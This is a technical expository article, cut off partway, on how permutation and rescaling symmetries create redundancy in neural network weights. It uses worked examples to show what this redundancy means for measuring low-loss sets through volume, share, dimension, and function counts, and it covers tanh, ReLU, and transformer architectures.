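# Permutation and rescaling symmetries and the size of neural network solution sets

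## Symmetries, low-loss sets and the meanings of "size"

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. The loss is a number that measures how far off the outputs are. A weight vector is one complete setting of all the weights and biases, and weight space is the space whose points are weight vectors. A network with a million adjustable numbers has a million-dimensional weight space.

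Different weight vectors can compute exactly the same function. A typical network arranges its units in layers, and reordering the units within a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but not the function. This is called permutation symmetry. Many networks also use the ReLU, an operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also keeps the function the same. This is called rescaling symmetry. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) attribute a significant portion of the redundancy in network weights to symmetries.

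Many different settings of the weights therefore implement each function that training finds, and all of them lie in the low-loss region. Whether this makes the region misleadingly large depends on what we mean by size and whether equivalent settings should count separately.

### A network with two hidden units

A network with one input, two ReLU units and one output is enough to show both symmetries. Each unit multiplies the input $x$ by an incoming weight $w$, adds a bias $b$ and applies the ReLU. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight $v$:

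$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2)$$

(Real networks usually add an output bias as well. It takes no part in either symmetry, so the example does without it.) Six numbers fix this network, so its weight space has six dimensions. Let $\theta$ be the weight vector

$$(w_1,b_1,v_1;\;w_2,b_2,v_2) = (1,\,1,\,2;\;\;3,\,-2,\,-1)$$

and call the two units A and B. On the input $x=2$, unit A computes $1\cdot 2+1=3$ and contributes $2\cdot 3=6$. Unit B computes $3\cdot 2-2=4$ and contributes $-4$. The output is 2.

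Swapping the units gives $(3,-2,-1;\;1,1,2)$. The output is now $-4+6$, which is still 2. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

If we start again from $\theta$, double A's incoming weight and bias, and halve its outgoing weight, the weight vector becomes $(2,2,1;\;3,-2,-1)$. Unit A now computes $2\cdot 2+2=6$ and contributes $1\cdot 6=6$, so the output is still 2. The output is unchanged on every input because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. The bias must double along with the incoming weight, because otherwise A would compute 5 and the output would be 1. The factor must also be positive. Multiplying by $-1$ would turn A's original 3 into $-3$, which the ReLU would replace with zero, and the output would fall to $-4$.

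Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write both operations in matrix form. For a layer with incoming weights $W$, biases $b$ and outgoing weights $V$, the combined operation is

$$W \to PDW,\qquad b\to PDb,\qquad V\to V(PD)^{-1}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors and $P$ is a permutation matrix. A layer of $n$ units has $n$ independent scale factors and $n!$ possible orders. The same operations apply at every hidden layer of a deep fully connected network, and in a convolutional network they act on whole channels (the filters that sweep across an image) instead of on single units. Other components bring other symmetries. Attention layers, the core of transformer language models, permit a much larger family of matrix transformations, and networks with smooth activations such as tanh keep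 the permutations but lose the positive rescalings.

### Low-loss sets, orbits and quotients

Suppose the training data consist of one example, with input 2 and desired output 2, and the loss is the squared error $(f(2)-2)^2$. Then $\theta$ has zero loss. The low-loss set consists of all weight vectors whose loss is below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it contains every choice of the six numbers for which $f(2)$ is between 1.9 and 2.1.

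The swapped and rescaled versions of $\theta$ belong to this set, since equal outputs mean equal loss. So does $(1,0,1;\;0,0,0)$, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. This function gives the right answer at $x=2$ but differs from the one $\theta$ computes, since at $x=0$ it gives 0 and $\theta$ gives 2. The low-loss set is therefore large for two unrelated reasons, which are that the data don't determine the function and that many weight vectors compute each function. More training examples would rule out more functions, but they could not distinguish weight vectors that compute the same function.

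The orbit of a weight vector is everything reachable from it by a given group of symmetries. Under permutation and rescaling together, the orbit of $\theta$ consists of all the vectors

$$(\lambda,\,\lambda,\,2/\lambda;\;\;3\mu,\,-2\mu,\,-1/\mu),\qquad \lambda,\mu>0$$

along with the same vectors with A and B exchanged. Geometrically it is two separate sheets, each a two-dimensional surface running off to infinity. No path inside the orbit joins them, because the outgoing weight in the first position is positive all over one sheet and negative all over the other. Zhao and colleagues describe the same pattern for networks in general: continuous symmetries such as rescaling stretch a single minimum of the loss into a connected set, while discrete ones such as permutation place copies of it elsewhere.

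A weight vector's functional equivalence class contains all the weight vectors that compute the same function on every input. Zhao and colleagues call it a fibre, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls it a neutral space, a term from the study of how genotypes map to phenotypes. The class always contains the orbit, and for $\theta$ the two are equal. The function computed by $\theta$ is zero up to $x=-1$, rises with slope 2 until $x=2/3$, and then falls with slope $-1$. Each unit can produce only one of the two bends, and if either unit were active to the left of its bend instead of the right, the function would no longer be flat to the left of $x=-1$.

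The class can also be larger than the orbit. If B's outgoing weight is changed from $-1$ to 0, B no longer affects the output, so its incoming weight and bias can take any values. The vectors $(1,1,2;\;3,-2,0)$ and $(1,1,2;\;5,7,0)$ therefore give the same function, but no swap or rescaling turns one into the other. Such a network is reducible, meaning that a narrower network could compute exactly the same function. Mathematicians have proved several theorems about when permutation and rescaling are the only redundancy.

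The quotient space counts each orbit as one point, so $\theta$, its swapped version and all its rescaled versions become a single point. Near that point, four numbers are enough to distinguish orbits, since two of the original six only set the scale. Counting each functional equivalence class as one point goes further and leaves exactly one point for each function the network can compute. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) works out this second quotient for networks with one hidden layer.

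Computations need actual weight vectors, so in practice people pick a representative, the one weight vector that stands for its orbit under some rule. One such rule scales each unit's incoming weight and bias to length 1 and then puts the unit with the larger outgoing weight first. Applied to $\theta$ it gives, after rounding,

$$(0.71,\,0.71,\,2.83;\;\;0.83,\,-0.55,\,-3.61)$$

and it gives the same six numbers from any other starting point in the orbit. A different rule would pick a different representative for the same point of the quotient.

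### Four meanings of size

Writers on this subject use "size" for at least four quantities, and often slide between them.

Absolute volume is ordinary volume, extended to as many dimensions as the weight space has. It can easily be infinite. In the example, if $(w_1,b_1,v_1)$ stays close to $(1,0,1)$ and $2w_2+b_2$ is negative, the second unit outputs zero on the only training input, so $v_2$ can be any number and the loss stays low. The low-loss set contains this whole unbounded region. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, encountered the same problem with real networks. Some pixel positions are unused in the handwritten-digit data on which they compared networks, so the weights on those pixels can grow without limit and have no measurable effect.

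A share avoids the infinity because it cannot exceed 1. It is the size of a set as a fraction of the whole space under a stated probability measure, usually the initialisation distribution, from which the random starting weights for training are drawn. Many shares are extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ that a random draw from the initialisation distribution would land near the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model. "Near" meant within a surrounding region where the model's predictions stay within 0.01 nats of the original in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. The estimate covers only the region around one weight vector and does not include the other copies of the function.

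Dimension counts independent directions and ignores extent. The weight vectors with exactly zero loss in the example satisfy one equation, $f(2)=2$, in six unknowns, so they form a five-dimensional set. Each sheet of $\theta$'s orbit has two dimensions. Both sets have zero six-dimensional volume, so volume does not distinguish them. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) uses functional dimension, which is the dimension of the set of functions reachable by infinitesimally small changes to the weights. At $\theta$ it is 4, because the two bend positions and two slope changes can all vary independently.

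The number of distinct functions, one of the four measures of size, is usually infinite because weights vary continuously, but it becomes finite if the inputs and outputs are restricted to finite sets. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. This gives $2^7=128$ possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and they checked that the network could express almost all of them. They then drew up to $10^{10}$ random weight vectors and counted how often each function appeared. A few simple functions appeared repeatedly, while most never appeared. They estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude by extrapolating from a curve that fitted the common functions well, since ten billion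 draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion. The sampled probabilities alone span many orders of magnitude, which is enough to show that two functions can have very different shares of weight space even though each adds one to the count.

The other way to get a finite count is to treat functions as the same when they differ by less than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ on every input. The covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the family lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. A crude estimate counts the points of a fine grid over a bounded weight space with $S$ dimensions, which gives a number of order $\varepsilon^{-S}$. Deng and colleagues showed that the two symmetries improve this to order $\varepsilon^{-(S-H)}/G$, where $H$ is the number of units with a free scale and $G$ is the number of possible orders. With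 its output bias restored, the two-unit network has $S=7$, $H=2$ and $G=2$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constant factors, the estimate drops from $10^{14}$ to $5\times10^9$. The network can still represent all the same functions, many of which the crude estimate counted repeatedly.

Quotienting can therefore change one kind of size without changing another. In the cube where all six numbers lie between $-10$ and 10, keeping only the weight vectors whose outgoing weights are in descending order removes half of the cube and halves the absolute volume of the low-loss set inside it. The low-loss set still fills the same fraction of the remaining region, has six dimensions, and contains the same functions.

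By contrast, fixing the scales of the two units reduces the dimension, from six in weight space to four in the quotient. The zero-loss set drops from five dimensions to three, so it is still one dimension short of the whole space. Six-dimensional volume doesn't apply to a four-dimensional space, so any statement about volume in the quotient needs a new measure. A natural candidate is the push-forward measure, which gives a set of orbits the total probability of all the weight vectors in them. By construction, taking the quotient then leaves shares unchanged.

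### Targets and basins of attraction

What to count matters when we think of training as an optimizing system. In the essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if perturbed along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill on an error function. If the program's current estimate is overwritten while it runs, it still arrives at the same answer.

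The target has to be small relative to the basin. Flint uses this condition to exclude a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules inside a bottle. The basin and the target are both the set of configurations in which the molecules are inside the bottle, so the system does not converge to a smaller set.

Training a neural network may fit Flint's definition, with low-loss weight vectors as the target and the starting points from which training succeeds as the basin. (Machine-learning authors sometimes use "basin" for the low-loss region itself, which is Flint's target.) *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) treats the size of a single function's basin of attraction as the probability that training from randomly drawn weights ends at that function. This counts all of the function's copies in weight space together. Flint's condition compares a target with a basin, and the target of training contains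 every reordering and every rescaling of each network in it. Judging whether that target is small therefore requires first deciding whether $\theta$ and its swapped twin count as one target configuration or two.

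## Which weight vectors compute the same function

It is easy to count $\theta$ and its swapped copy as one configuration, because a known operation turns one into the other. But when a functional equivalence class is larger than the orbit, dividing out the known symmetries still leaves the same function counted more than once. How often this happens depends on the activation (the function each unit applies to its weighted sum), the number of layers and the weights themselves.

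### Tanh networks

The answer is simplest for tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation with values between $-1$ and 1. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orders and $2^n$ sign patterns, so each network has $2^n\,n!$ equivalent versions, or 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten. These versions are separate points because tanh has no positive rescaling symmetry, which would extend each point into a continuous set of equivalent weights.

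Héctor Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, proved that a tanh network with one hidden layer has no other equivalents of the same width, provided that it is irreducible. Irreducibility requires three things:

- Every unit has at least one nonzero outgoing weight.
- Every unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight. (Otherwise it outputs a constant, which the output bias could supply.)
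- No two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or the same up to an overall change of sign.

A network that fails one of these conditions contains a unit that we can delete or merge into another without changing the function. Sussmann proved that a network that meets all three has the smallest width that can compute its function, and that any other network of that width with the same function is a reordered and sign-flipped version of it. A network fails a condition only when its weights satisfy an exact equality, so the weight vectors that fail have zero volume. For almost every weight vector of such a network, permutations and sign flips therefore produce all the weight vectors of the same width that compute the same function.

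Fefferman and Markel (1993) extended the result to deep tanh networks under further conditions on the weights, where the function also determines the architecture. The survey by Zhao and colleagues also lists a theorem by Albertini and Sontag (1993) for activations with $\sigma(0)=0$, $\sigma'(0)\neq0$ and $\sigma''(0)=0$, conditions that tanh satisfies. More recently, Vlačić and Bölcskei settled the question for tanh networks of any architecture. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) recount in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* that the single identity $\tanh(t)=-\tanh(-t)$ turned out to generate all of the single-layer symmetries, and that no others exist.

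### One hidden layer of ReLUs

ReLU isn't odd, but it satisfies a related identity, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)+z$. Suppose we negate a unit's incoming weights and bias but keep its outgoing weight $v$. The bend stays in the same place, and the unit becomes active on the other side of it. The function changes only by the linear term $v(wx+b)$. If we negate several units in this way and their linear terms add up to zero, the function doesn't change.

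Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020), in *Notes on the symmetries of 2-layer ReLU-networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, they proved that permutation and positive rescaling are the only symmetries except in a degenerate case, in which two units switch on and off along the same boundary. Taken literally, that summary is too strong. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a counterexample with three separate boundaries, the tent function

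$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

which rises from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. Turning all three units round gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The two expressions differ by $(x+1)-2x+(x-1)=0$, so they are the same function. Neither network is reducible, since the tent has three bends and each unit can produce only one. No permutation or positive rescaling turns one network into the other, because these operations cannot reverse a weight's sign, and the incoming weights are all positive in the first network and all negative in the second.

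Theiss and colleagues also derive a test for equivalence. It splits each ReLU into a bend and a linear part, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12 z$. For every boundary $q$, add up the outgoing weights of the units that switch there, each multiplied by the length of that unit's incoming weight vector (with the bias included):

$$\beta_q=\sum_{j\text{ with boundary }q}\lVert(w_j,b_j)\rVert\,v_j$$

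The linear and constant parts then add up to a single remainder, $r(x)$. Two weight vectors are equivalent under the symmetries listed in the paper exactly when they have the same $\beta_q$ for every $q$ and the same $r$. The paper does not claim that its list is complete in general. For a single hidden ReLU layer, though, this test also determines whether two weight vectors compute the same function, because $\beta_q$ measures how sharply the function bends at boundary $q$, and $r$ is what remains after subtracting the bends.

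So an irreducible network with one hidden layer has extra equivalents only if the linear terms of some of its units cancel. The two-unit network $\theta$ from the previous section has no such cancellation, because its units' linear terms, $2x+2$ and $-3x+2$, and their sum, $-x+4$, are all nonzero. Cancellation requires an exact equation between weights, so the exceptions again have zero volume.

### Hidden symmetries in deeper networks

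With a second hidden layer, equivalences beyond permutation and rescaling no longer require exact coincidences among the weights. A unit in the second layer receives only the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero on every input, and still does after any sufficiently small change to them. If their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a unit with five inputs has all six parameters negative with probability $1/2^6$, or one in 64.

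*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* uses "hidden symmetry" to mean any equivalence that permutation and rescaling do not account for. It describes three mechanisms besides permanently inactive units, and a network with one input $x$ can illustrate each.

Sometimes two units in consecutive layers are never active on the same input. Let the first layer compute $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let a unit in the second layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(q+cp-1)$. When $x$ is negative, $p$ is zero, so $c$ has no effect. When $x$ is positive, $q$ is zero, so the second-layer unit is inactive for every $c\le0$. Every $c\le0$ therefore gives the same function.

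A later ReLU can also remove a bend that an earlier layer created. For every $s\ge-5$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+s)-5-s)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$. The inner unit bends at $x=-s$, but when $s>-5$ the outer unit outputs zero just to either side of that bend, so changing $s$ moves the bend without changing the function.

In the remaining mechanism, the outputs of a layer lie on a lower-dimensional surface, at least over the inputs for which the next unit is active. Suppose the first layer computes $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$. For positive $x$, $h_2$ is always $h_1+1$, so we can add any multiple of $h_1-h_2+1$ to the next unit's weighted sum without changing it. The unit

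$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+t)h_1+(1-t)h_2-4+t\big)$$

computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-3)$ for every $t<4$. (For $x\le0$ the sum inside is negative, so the relation between $h_1$ and $h_2$ doesn't matter there.)

The hidden symmetries in these examples all persist under small changes to the weights, so networks with hidden symmetries occupy a region of positive volume once there are two hidden layers. Networks without them can occupy positive volume too. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, proved this for architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* proves it for architectures in which every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Neither theorem covers, for example, networks with three inputs and hidden layers of five, two and four units, for which the question was still open in 2023.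 Both theorems show only that some region without hidden symmetries exists, and that region may be a small part of weight space.

The proof for wide layers builds on a method by Rolnick and Kording (2020) for recovering weights from the function. Each unit has a boundary in input space, where its weighted sum is zero. The boundary of a second-layer unit is a surface that bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit, because the first-layer unit switches on or off there. The angle of the bend gives the weight between the two units. If all pairs of units in adjacent layers have crossing boundaries, and some general-position conditions hold, the function determines all the weights up to permutation and rescaling. The proof constructs such a network by giving each unit after the first layer positive incoming weights and a large negative bias. The unit's boundary then meets every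 ray that starts at the origin and runs through non-negative values, and with a suitable bias it also crosses every boundary of the previous layer. These crossings remain when the weights change slightly, so a whole region has no hidden symmetries.

Deep equivalences can also regroup the inputs themselves. Take three inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$ between 0 and 1. The networks

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(1-y-z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big)$$

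have the same architecture and both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y-z)$, although their first layers combine different inputs. The equality is a law of logic in disguise. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values run from 0 to 1, "$x$ or $y$" has the value $\min(1,x+y)$ and "not $x$" has the value $1-x$. The two networks compute the negations of "$x$ or ($y$ or $z$)" and "($x$ or $y$) or $z$".

Zhang and Bölcskei translate the problem into this kind of logic. Their procedure extracts from each network a formula with the same values as the network, rewrites the formula using the axioms, and builds a network from the result. A theorem by Chang guarantees that the axioms can transform any formula into any other with the same values. They conclude that two non-degenerate ReLU networks compute the same function on the unit cube exactly when finitely many applications of the axioms turn one network's formula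 into the other's. Integer weights need only the basic axioms, while rational and real weights need additional ones for division and multiplication. The result covers networks of different depths and widths. It does not measure how much of a given weight space a class of equivalent networks fills, and the intermediate steps of a derivation need not correspond to networks.

### Functional dimension

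For a particular deep network, ruling out hidden symmetries directly takes too much computation. A practical alternative is to compute the functional dimension introduced in the previous section. Choose inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, record how the output at each input responds to each weight, and stack these gradients into a matrix, the Jacobian of the map from parameters to outputs. For a network with one output,

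$$\dim_{\mathrm{fun}}(\theta)=\sup_{x_1,\dots,x_m}\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_1)\\ \vdots\\ \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_m)\end{pmatrix}\;\le\; D-H$$

where $D$ is the number of parameters and $H$ the number of hidden units. The generic upper bound follows from rescaling. Each hidden unit supplies one direction in weight space along which the function doesn't change, and these $H$ directions are independent as long as the weights are nonzero. For $\theta$ the bound is $6-2=4$, which $\theta$ attains.

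A weight vector that attains the bound has no additional continuous family of equivalents around it. It can still have isolated equivalents elsewhere; for example, both versions of the tent network have the full dimension, $9-3=6$. Functional dimension can differ between weight vectors that compute the same function. In the one-unit network $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, the settings $(w,b,v)=(1,0,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$ both compute zero. The dimension is 1 at the first setting because a small change in $v$ produces a nonzero function. It is 0 at the second because the unit is inactive and its outgoing weight is zero, so no infinitesimal change has an effect.

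*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* includes an experiment that estimates how common full functional dimension is among randomly initialised networks. The authors used fully connected networks with one output and with the input and all hidden layers of equal width, and drew 5,000 weight vectors for each architecture. They evaluated the Jacobian on random inputs, 100 times as many as the largest possible dimension. For the smallest network, with three hidden layers of five units, that means 95 parameters, a maximum dimension of 80 and 8,000 inputs. The percentages with full dimension were:

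| Input dimension and width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries therefore become more common with depth and rarer when width and input dimension increase together. Widening only the hidden layers, with the input dimension kept at 5, did not make them rarer, and the proportion with full dimension fell slightly. One proposed explanation is that two units' boundaries are more likely to meet in a higher-dimensional input space.

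In the shallower and wider networks, the measured dimensions clustered at values spaced roughly one layer width apart. The authors found this puzzling, because they calculated that a permanently inactive unit should lower the dimension by twice the width. They assumed that the unit has as many outgoing as incoming weights. But in these networks, a unit in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight, so a permanently inactive one lowers the dimension by the width plus one, which is close to the observed spacing. Inactive units in the last hidden layer may therefore explain at least some of the clusters.

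A finite sample of inputs can only underestimate the rank, so the percentages are, if anything, too low. They describe small, untrained networks and could change during training.

### Reducible networks

Networks with more units than their function needs depart furthest from the simple picture. Such a network may contain duplicate units, units with zero outgoing weight, or dead ReLUs, which output zero on every input. In each case, some weights can change without changing the function.

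If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values, as in the two-unit example. If a ReLU is dead, its outgoing weights can take any values, and its incoming weights can vary as long as it remains dead. If units are duplicates, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Two ReLUs also count as duplicates if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's, since rescaling can make them equal.

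To see what duplicates do, add a third unit to the network $\theta$, whose units were $A=(1,1,2)$ and $B=(3,-2,-1)$, each written as incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight. Split $A$ between the first and third positions:

$$(1,1,a;\;\;3,-2,-1;\;\;1,1,2-a)$$

The two copies of $A$ contribute $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+(2-a)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, so the function is the same for every real number $a$. The outgoing weights could be 1 and 1, or 102 and $-100$. Splitting one unit produces a line of equivalent weight vectors, and rescaling the units separately adds three more dimensions.

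At $a=2$ the third unit has zero outgoing weight, so its incoming weight and bias become free as well. At $a=0$ the same happens to the first unit. The line therefore joins two regions in which different units are idle. This is enough to exchange $A$ and $B$ without ever changing the function:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with unit 3 idle | $(1,1,2)$ | $(3,-2,-1)$ | $(1,1,0)$ |
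| Shift $A$'s outgoing weight to unit 3 | $(1,1,0)$ | $(3,-2,-1)$ | $(1,1,2)$ |
| Give unit 1 the incoming weight and bias of $B$ | $(3,-2,0)$ | $(3,-2,-1)$ | $(1,1,2)$ |
| Shift $B$'s outgoing weight to unit 1 | $(3,-2,-1)$ | $(3,-2,0)$ | $(1,1,2)$ |
| Give unit 2 the incoming weight and bias of $A$ | $(3,-2,-1)$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $(1,1,2)$ |
| Shift $A$'s outgoing weight to unit 2 | $(3,-2,-1)$ | $(1,1,2)$ | $(1,1,0)$ |

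Each row is reached from the one above by moving along a straight line in weight space, and the function is constant along each line. With two units, the orbit of $\theta$ consisted of two separate sheets, which adding one spare unit connects.

Without a spare unit, any continuous path that exchanges two units has to leave the equivalence class. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Şimşek and colleagues, 2019) constructs paths on which the weights of two units move together until they coincide, at what the paper calls a permutation point, and then separate in exchanged positions. At the permutation point, the network has two identical units and generally computes a worse function, so the loss is higher than at either end of the path. A permutation point also lies on a plateau. If the next layer has $k$ units, we can shift outgoing weight from one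 identical unit to the other in $k$ independent directions without changing the loss. From this plateau, we can reach every ordering of the layer's units at the same loss.

Şimşek and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the loss landscape in overparameterized neural networks* that adding one unit to each hidden layer of the smallest network that can reach zero loss joins all its zero-loss points into a single connected set, provided those points are isolated and are permutations of one another. They also counted the affine subspaces that make up this set for networks with one hidden layer and an activation function that has no sign-flip or rescaling symmetry.

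The count comes from assigning a role to each unit. Suppose the function needs $r$ units and the network has $r+1$. Every needed unit must appear at least once, which leaves one unit over. If that unit duplicates one of the others, there are $r$ choices for which one, and $(r+1)!/2$ arrangements for each choice, since exchanging the two copies gives the same piece. If the extra unit has zero outgoing weight instead, there are $(r+1)!$ arrangements. The total is

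$$(r+1)!\left(\frac r2+1\right)$$

For $r=2$ this gives 12 pieces, compared with two isolated points for the smallest network. For $r=10$ it gives about 240 million pieces, compared with 3.6 million points. With more spare units, some can also form groups whose members share the same incoming weights and have outgoing weights that add up to zero. Each such group adds further possibilities.

In *Functional equivalence and path connectivity of reducible hyperbolic tangent networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) gave an algorithmic description of the full equivalence class of any reducible tanh network with one hidden layer, meaning one with redundant units. Any two members of such a class are connected by a path of straight segments within the class, and at most seven segments are needed if more than half of the units are redundant. The equivalence class of an irreducible tanh network is a finite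 set of isolated points, but a single redundant unit is enough to make the class connected.

The members of such a class can also differ in how they process inputs internally. Researchers often compare networks by measuring how similar the hidden layer's responses are for each pair of inputs. Permuting the units doesn't affect these similarities, but spare units can change them almost arbitrarily. Theiss and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide ReLU networks with the same function can have similarity patterns whose correlation with any chosen reference pattern is close to 1 or close to $-1$, if the test inputs are affinely independent (no input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed). For ten test inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough.

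Duplicate units and zero outgoing weights require exact equalities, so the weight vectors that have them occupy zero volume in weight space, however large their equivalence classes. But weight vectors with dead units in later layers occupy regions of positive volume.

### Transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates attention layers with ordinary feedforward layers. An attention layer contains several parallel heads. Each head uses a query matrix $W^Q$ and a key matrix $W^K$ to compute how much each position in the text draws on every other position, and a value matrix $W^V$ and an output matrix $W^O$ to determine what information passes between them.

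Reordering the heads together with their matrices leaves the function unchanged, just as reordering units does. Each head also has two continuous symmetries, which Zhao and colleagues derive in their survey. Queries and keys affect the result only through the product $W^Q(W^K)^{\mathsf T}$, and for any invertible matrix $g$,

$$(W^Qg^{-1})(W^Kg^{\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T}=W^Q(W^K)^{\mathsf T}$$

The value and output matrices can likewise change by $W^V\to W^Vg^{-1}$ and $W^O\to gW^O$, with a separate choice of $g$. Here $g$ can be any invertible matrix, whereas a ReLU layer allows only one positive factor per unit. Many recent models encode position by inserting a rotation between queries and keys. In these models, the query–key symmetry shrinks to the matrices that commute with the rotations, while the value–output symmetry is unaffected.

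Other components add smaller symmetries. A softmax turns the final scores into probabilities using only the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to the weights behind every score does not change the probabilities. Normalisation layers, which standardise the size of their input, add further scaling symmetries.

The feedforward layers keep their permutation symmetry, but in many transformers they have no rescaling symmetry because they use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It is defined by $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $z=1$, doubling the input gives $\mathrm{GELU}(2)\approx1.95$, while doubling the output gives $2\,\mathrm{GELU}(1)\approx1.68$. GELU does satisfy $\mathrm{GELU}(z)-\mathrm{GELU}(-z)=z$, the same identity that made it possible to reverse the sign of a ReLU unit's input.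 The three-unit cancellation behind the tent function therefore also works for GELU, so permutations aren't always the only symmetry of a GELU layer, even when none of its units is redundant.

### What is still unknown

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write that for most architectures outside the tanh and ReLU families, it is still unknown whether symmetries exist and how many there are. Researchers have derived symmetries by hand for each new architecture. The paper proposes automating the search by training one network to generate changes to the weights of another. Training rewards changes that preserve the second network's outputs and that combine consistently, so that two changes made in succession have the same effect as the corresponding combined change.

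Most of the new symmetries found this way are data-dependent, meaning they preserve the outputs on a given batch of inputs but can alter them on other inputs. The paper gives an explicit construction for a layer with more hidden units than the batch has inputs. For a batch of $k$ inputs, $k$ hidden units serve as compensators, and the weights of all the other units can be changed in any way. If the compensators' responses to the batch are linearly independent, solving a system of linear equations gives the outgoing weights of the compensators that restore the original outputs. A network with 4 input units, 16 hidden units and 2 output units has 96 weights, and 72 of them can vary freely in this way for a batch of four inputs.

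One test applied learned transformations to part of one feedforward layer in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The transformations were meant to preserve the model's outputs on a fixed passage of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and those outputs changed about 129 times less than under random edits of similar size. However, the edits were small, changing the selected weights by a median of 0.069%. In a separate test on a small sigmoid network, the transformed weights changed the outputs much more on new inputs than on the inputs used to find them.

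Transformations like these connect weight vectors that compute different functions that agree on the data, so neither quotient from the previous section would merge those vectors. For transformers, it remains unknown whether the symmetries listed above account for every pair of weight vectors that compute the same function.

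## Dividing out permutations: smaller volume, unchanged share

Feedforward networks have permutation symmetry whatever activation they use, and the orbit of a weight vector under permutations is a finite set of points. This makes permutations the easiest symmetry to divide out, and we can calculate the effect exactly. Counting each orbit as one point reduces the absolute volume of the low-loss set by an enormous factor but leaves its share of weight space unchanged.

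### Why the share stays the same

In a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and all weights and biases between $-B$ and $B$, reordering the units only permutes the coordinates of the weight vector. The matrix for this permutation has determinant $1$ or $-1$, so reordering preserves volume.

Permuting the neurons in a hidden layer also preserves probability under the usual initialisation schemes. These draw all the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, and either do the same for the biases or set them all to zero. Exchanging independent draws from the same distribution gives an equally likely result. Shen (2023) points out in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* that this covers the Xavier and He schemes.

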